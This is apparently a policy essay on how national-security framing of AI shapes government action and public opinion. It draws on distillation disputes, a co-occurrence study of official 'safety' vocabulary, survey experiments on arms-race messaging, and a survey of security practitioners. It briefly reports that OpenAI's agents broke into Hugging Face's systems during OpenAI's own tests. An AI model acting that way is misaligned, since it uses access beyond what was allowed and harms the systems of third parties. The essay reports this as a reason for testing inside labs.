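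In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. In the same report, an American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up as much as they had, while two people who know the Chinese developers said it was one reason among several.

Aschenbrenner's plan to lock down the labs would not stop distillation, because a distiller can work through accounts instead of breaking in, and it can open those accounts in other countries or under false names. A lab can watch for suspicious patterns of questions, and the agencies' warning may help. The only complete defence is to stop selling access, which would also cut off honest customers.

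Restrictions can also help Chinese developers win customers. A European company that lost Fable 5 overnight had a good reason to try a Chinese model. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, and that the June order encouraged AI development in Asia.

Distillation's effect on people is a separate question from its effect on the American lead in AI. A cheap Chinese model may be the best that a clinic in a poor country can afford. It may also lack the safeguards of the model it was distilled from, and British officials have found criminals using cheap open models for attacks. A security agency that measures the damage only by how many months of its lead the United States loses will miss the benefit to the clinic and may underrate the risk of misuse.

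### A security argument for cooperation

Security language does not always lead to restrictions. In July 2026 the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, used it to call for international guardrails on AI. Like Lutnick, she could say she was protecting her country, but she wanted other governments to take part.

The difference probably has a lot to do with each country's position. The United States has models and chips that other countries want, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes the administration using them to influence its partners. Britain relies heavily on American models and could lose access to the next one as suddenly as the EU lost Mythos. Common rules would make Britain safer while requiring it to give up little. Chatham House suggested that month that such cooperation might include sharing information about dangerous systems and keeping emergency lines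 open between governments.

Cooper's speech is not binding, so it is only weak evidence that security language produces agreements. It does count against the idea that such language must lead governments to hoard. Bessent's proposal for a joint warning system with China suggests that American officials can also favour cooperation when they expect to benefit.

### What governments mean by "safety"

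Speeches and orders are easy to pick selectively, so a wider set of documents is useful. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, by Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang, compares official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

Guo and Zhang moved a window of 15 words through each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They then scored each pair by how much more often the two terms met than chance would predict:

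Score = ln[P(a and b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))] ÷ −ln P(a and b)

P is the share of windows that contain a given term or pair. If "safety" appears in 100 of 1,000 windows and "robustness" in 50, chance predicts that they will appear together in 5. If they appear together in 20, the score is about 0.35. The score is 0 when two terms appear together only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always appear together.

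The pairs form a network. Guo and Zhang searched it for the terms with the most links and the terms linked to other well-connected terms.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan*, which means both safety and security |
| Terms linked to other well-connected terms | Conformity assessment, notified body | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
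| Term closest to "safety" | Health (0.52) | Robustness (0.38) | Stability (0.24) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to improve, and China as part of the society it wants to keep stable. This could cause trouble in negotiations, because American and Chinese diplomats might both promise "safe" AI when the Americans mean reliable software and the Chinese mean control over what the AI writes.

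The American results are surprising after the events of June, because the leading terms concern schools, jobs, courts and health, and none refers to China or war. But the texts included Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the network partly describes a policy that no longer exists.

Word patterns are also weak evidence of what officials do. Counting words that appear together within a 15-word window doesn't distinguish "AI improves safety" from "AI threatens safety". It also can't show whether an agency enforced a rule or had the staff to try. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic affected more people in one evening than many strategy papers do, but no collection of published policy would include it.

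### More testing, but of what?

The national security framing has increased the testing of advanced models. A government that had opposed regulating AI issued the June executive order, apparently because it feared hacking. Years of warnings about other harms had not persuaded it to act. The testing period is shorter than some officials wanted. Chatham House says the order reportedly allowed 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

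Much of this work is secret. Under the executive order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are advanced enough for the order to cover. Some secrecy is sensible, because a published list of dangerous hacking tasks would help hackers. But developers can't plan for a threshold they don't know, and foreign governments can't tell whether their hospitals should prepare for cyberattacks.

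Treating AI as a national security issue has not made the US government consistently tough on rivals either. By July 2026 the export control bureau had not added a company or organisation to its blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global. During the same period it cut off America's allies from two American models. Supporters of the framing could fairly say that this was bad national security policy, and that Aschenbrenner or Hendrycks would have done it differently. That defends the framing in theory, but people still have to live under the policies that governments carry out in its name.

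The June order excluded people abroad by nationality, which is evidence that the national security framing led to their neglect. The evidence is weaker for ordinary users, because an administration that dislikes regulation might have left chatbot safety to the states and the courts however it framed AI.

The record on loss of control is the most worrying part. In June officials tried to prevent misuse of Fable 5 by restricting who could log in. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. No foreign customer was involved, so an export rule could not have stopped them. Chatham House also notes that restricting models just before release does not slow their development. To catch a failure like OpenAI's, government testers would have to be inside the labs while developers were still building and testing a model, well before the 30 days that the executive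 order offers them.

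## Does the framing change what people and officials support?

People who want government testers inside AI labs can argue that testing would protect the nation, ordinary people or humanity. Campaigners and officials assume that the choice of argument affects how much support they get. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to read different texts and then asking everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference in the answers can be attributed to the texts.

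### Three texts about an arms race

The experiment that best fits this question was reported almost four years before ChatGPT came out. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults. The polling firm YouGov matched and weighted the sample to resemble the adult population. The researchers registered their analysis in advance (*Appendix A*), so they couldn't pick the most striking result afterwards.

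Everyone read that analysts thought an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, while each of the others read one further text:

- National rivalry: some military and technology leaders wanted the government to spend much more on AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a National Security Council official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
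- Risk of war: both countries might rush out military systems that they could not understand or control, and cause an accident involving nuclear weapons. Elon Musk warned that the competition was the most likely cause of a third world war.
- Common humanity: the same warning about accidents, followed by Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation or, with proper management, do the world good.

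Respondents then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages. The weighted results in *Appendix B* come out as follows:

| Text | People | More military AI: agree | More military AI: disagree | Cooperate with China: agree | Cooperate with China: disagree |
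|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| National rivalry | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Risk of war | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

With about 500 people in each group, a gap of up to roughly six percentage points in the share who agreed could easily be due to chance. The only clear effect was that the text about war reduced support for military AI. Zhang and Dafoe put the reduction at 27%, which refers to the average score on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). That score fell by about 0.17 points, from roughly 0.6. The share who agreed fell by only three percentage points.

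Even this effect may be partly due to chance. Three texts and two statements make six comparisons, and even if none of the texts had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one comparison looking significant at the usual 5% level.

The appeal to national rivalry did not increase support for military AI. One likely reason is that the control group had also read about an arms race with China, so the extra text added little. The war and humanity texts are hard to compare because they contained the same warning and differed mainly in the quotation at the end. Hawking's more hopeful words may have softened the warning. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of changing whose safety is at stake.

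Zhang and Dafoe's most useful finding may be that people did not see military AI investment and cooperation as alternatives. The correlation between support for the two was −0.05, practically zero. Among people who had read about the risk of war, it was −0.12 (*Appendix C*), so they were slightly more likely to see a conflict. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that future messages should explain that military investment could make cooperation less likely. This would tell people something new about the policy's consequences, and it could work whether the speaker appealed to the nation or to humanity.

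### What newer AI research adds

More recent research provides more evidence about what people want from AI policy than about how wording changes their preferences. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which researchers randomly varied the features of hypothetical policies to see which ones people preferred. On average, people preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was modest for AI in workplaces and policing but stronger for military AI.

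This counts against the assumption that people become more nationalistic when a subject involves weapons. However, it is easier to favour international rules in a survey than to accept the sacrifices they require. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (July 2026) found that 43% of Americans considered it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI. Many of them might support a treaty but object when it required American labs to slow down.

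Fear of AI does not always make people want less of it either. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who saw AI as risky were more likely to support its military use, the opposite of what it had predicted. Some may have reasoned that if AI is dangerous, their own army should have it. Others may have meant only that AI is important when they called it risky. The survey measured a correlation, and the paper leaves the effects of framing to future work. Still, campaigners should be careful about which danger they describe. A warning about powerful enemy weapons could increase demand for the same weapons at home, while Zhang and Dafoe's warning about an accidental war seems to have reduced it.

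The effect was larger in a 2015 American experiment on autonomous weapons. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that 61% of people supported the weapons when the text said they would protect American soldiers and work better than the alternatives. Support was 41% when the text presented them as offensive and no more effective. The texts differed in more than wording because they also made different claims about how well the weapons worked, so we can't tell how much of the 20-point gap came from concern for soldiers and how much from wanting a more effective weapon.

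Some campaigners have chosen to start with harms to ordinary people. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommends a story that begins with jobs, privacy and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face incident, and only then raises catastrophic misuse and AI that threatens humans by itself. The firm says this works with men and women of both ideologies. The story ends with calls for government tests, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch" and stronger export controls, so a message about ordinary people leads to measures that many national security officials would support. Message tests help campaigns choose their words, but only a randomised comparison with a rival story, such as one that begins with China, could show that this opening works better.

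### Climate change as health, jobs or security

Climate researchers have tested framing more often. In December 2010 Myers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,127 Americans to read a news article that presented climate change as a problem for the environment, public health or national security. Readers marked the passages that made them feel hopeful or angry, according to Big Think's *NPR News on Framing Global Warming as a Public Health Threat*. The health article generally produced more hope and less anger than the other two. The national security article risked backfiring by angering people who already doubted or dismissed climate change.

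The national security argument did not win over doubters, though a campaigner might have expected it to. Perhaps doubters felt that someone was using the army's reputation to sell them a policy they disliked. But the experiment measured feelings about an article, and a reader can feel hopeful after reading one and still vote against a carbon tax.

Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, measured support more directly. In two experiments with 1,664 Americans in total, they justified climate policy either by the climate risks it would reduce or by its benefits to the economy, communities or health. They measured support for government policy, willingness to change one's own behaviour and willingness to act as an "environmental citizen". Compared with the climate-risk justification, the economic, community and health justifications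 had no statistically significant effect on any of the three measures. They did no better among climate sceptics, for whom some of the estimates were negative.

These results count against the idea that the right wording will increase support, although the experiments did not include a national security text. Bernauer and McGrath also failed to reproduce an earlier study that had found framing effects, even where they deliberately used similar wording. They suspect that published research overstates the effect of framing because researchers often don't publish experiments that find no effect.

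Their explanation is that most people are already "pre-treated" by years of competing claims about climate change and by news they chose to suit their politics, so one more paragraph makes little difference. Framing should matter more among people who know little about a subject or have mixed feelings about it. Most Americans may have fit that description for AI in 2018, yet Zhang and Dafoe's texts still had little effect. More than a billion people now use AI, so fewer people have no opinion of it.

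Bernauer and McGrath advise climate campaigners to keep talking mainly about climate risk, because money and public attention are limited and the benefits of switching to another framing are doubtful. Applied to AI, their advice would be to describe the danger accurately and spend little effort looking for a more appealing framing.

### What 111 national security practitioners think

If the national security framing determined which policies people support, those who work with it every day should be the most eager to race. The best recent evidence on their views is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, supported by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that IST sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed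 surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. They included retired generals, diplomats and former National Security Council staff.

When asked for the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation was second, at 51%. Humans gradually handing decisions to AI systems tied for third with security flaws in AI systems, at 39% each.

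IST did not ask respondents to rank loss of control directly against rival states. "Adversaries" could also include terrorists, and gradually handing over decisions is only one way to lose control. A separate question about military AI comes closer to that comparison. The top concern, which 62% of respondents put in their top three, was that AI would speed up military decisions beyond what human commanders could handle. Autonomous weapons that kill without human authorisation came second, and an adversary's AI eroding American technological superiority came third.

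They also took loss of control seriously. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, though they disagreed widely, with the middle half of estimates running from 15% to 75%. Twenty-six percent of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then asked how high a risk of such a catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions, and 61% of them estimated that the risk was at or above the limit they gave. The other respondents may have thought differently, and declining to name a limit does not necessarily mean that a person is worried.

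Their policy preferences look little like a plan for winning a race:

- Arms control: 61% wanted the United States to pursue agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were opposed.
- Speed or safety: 32% leaned towards safety, 29% towards speed, and 38% wanted a balance.
- Type of AI: only 10% would give priority to systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous.
- Red lines: 96% said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. A ban on AI in mass surveillance was the least popular of the proposed limits, with 52%.

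The last figure is close to what critics of the national security framing would predict, since nearly half of these practitioners did not want a red line against mass surveillance. But a small majority wanted one, so it would be wrong to assume that security officials don't care about surveillance.

Respondents were less confident about how to get international agreement. More than a third were extremely concerned about the lack of international norms for military AI, yet respondents rated international coordination as the least effective way to reduce catastrophic risk and testing models as the most effective. This ranking may reflect a realistic judgement about diplomacy or what American officials know how to do.

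The sample probably makes the profession look more worried about AI than it is. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) recruited through its own network and asked participants to suggest others, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who consider AI important are probably overrepresented. On the other hand, the survey closed a day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), Tkeshelashvili says that the summer's incidents would surely have influenced the answers.

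In the same press release, the Future of Life Institute's Hamza Chaudhry says it is time to treat AI as "a core national security priority". The institute evidently expects national security language to help its campaign against superintelligence.

### Why officials may respond differently from the public

Survey experiments may misjudge how much a framing affects voters. Participants usually read one paragraph and answer a few minutes later, whereas voters hear politicians repeat a message for years while opponents attack it. Repetition could make a framing much more powerful than it looks in a survey, but the opponents' replies could cancel that effect. Bernauer and McGrath therefore call for experiments that test competing messages against each other.

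A framing can also affect policy without changing public opinion. The June order on Anthropic's models depended on an agency with the legal power to act, not on voters. Calling a model a danger to national security makes export controls and classified tests available to officials, while calling it a danger to consumers would involve different laws and officials. Surveys of the public can't measure this effect, which may be larger than any change in opinion.

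The IST survey does not show how framing affects officials either, because everyone answered the same questions about national security. Working in a defence ministry might make people worry about adversaries, or people who already worry about adversaries might choose to work there.

A better test would give officials the same report of an AI incident, but vary whether it opens with danger to the country, to individual people or to humanity. The researchers could ask each official to divide a budget between, for example, catching spies, protecting hospitals and studying loss of control. They would need far more people than IST recruited. If they split 111 officials into three groups of 37, a gap of up to about 23 percentage points between two groups could easily be chance, and none of the texts about an arms race had an effect close to that size.
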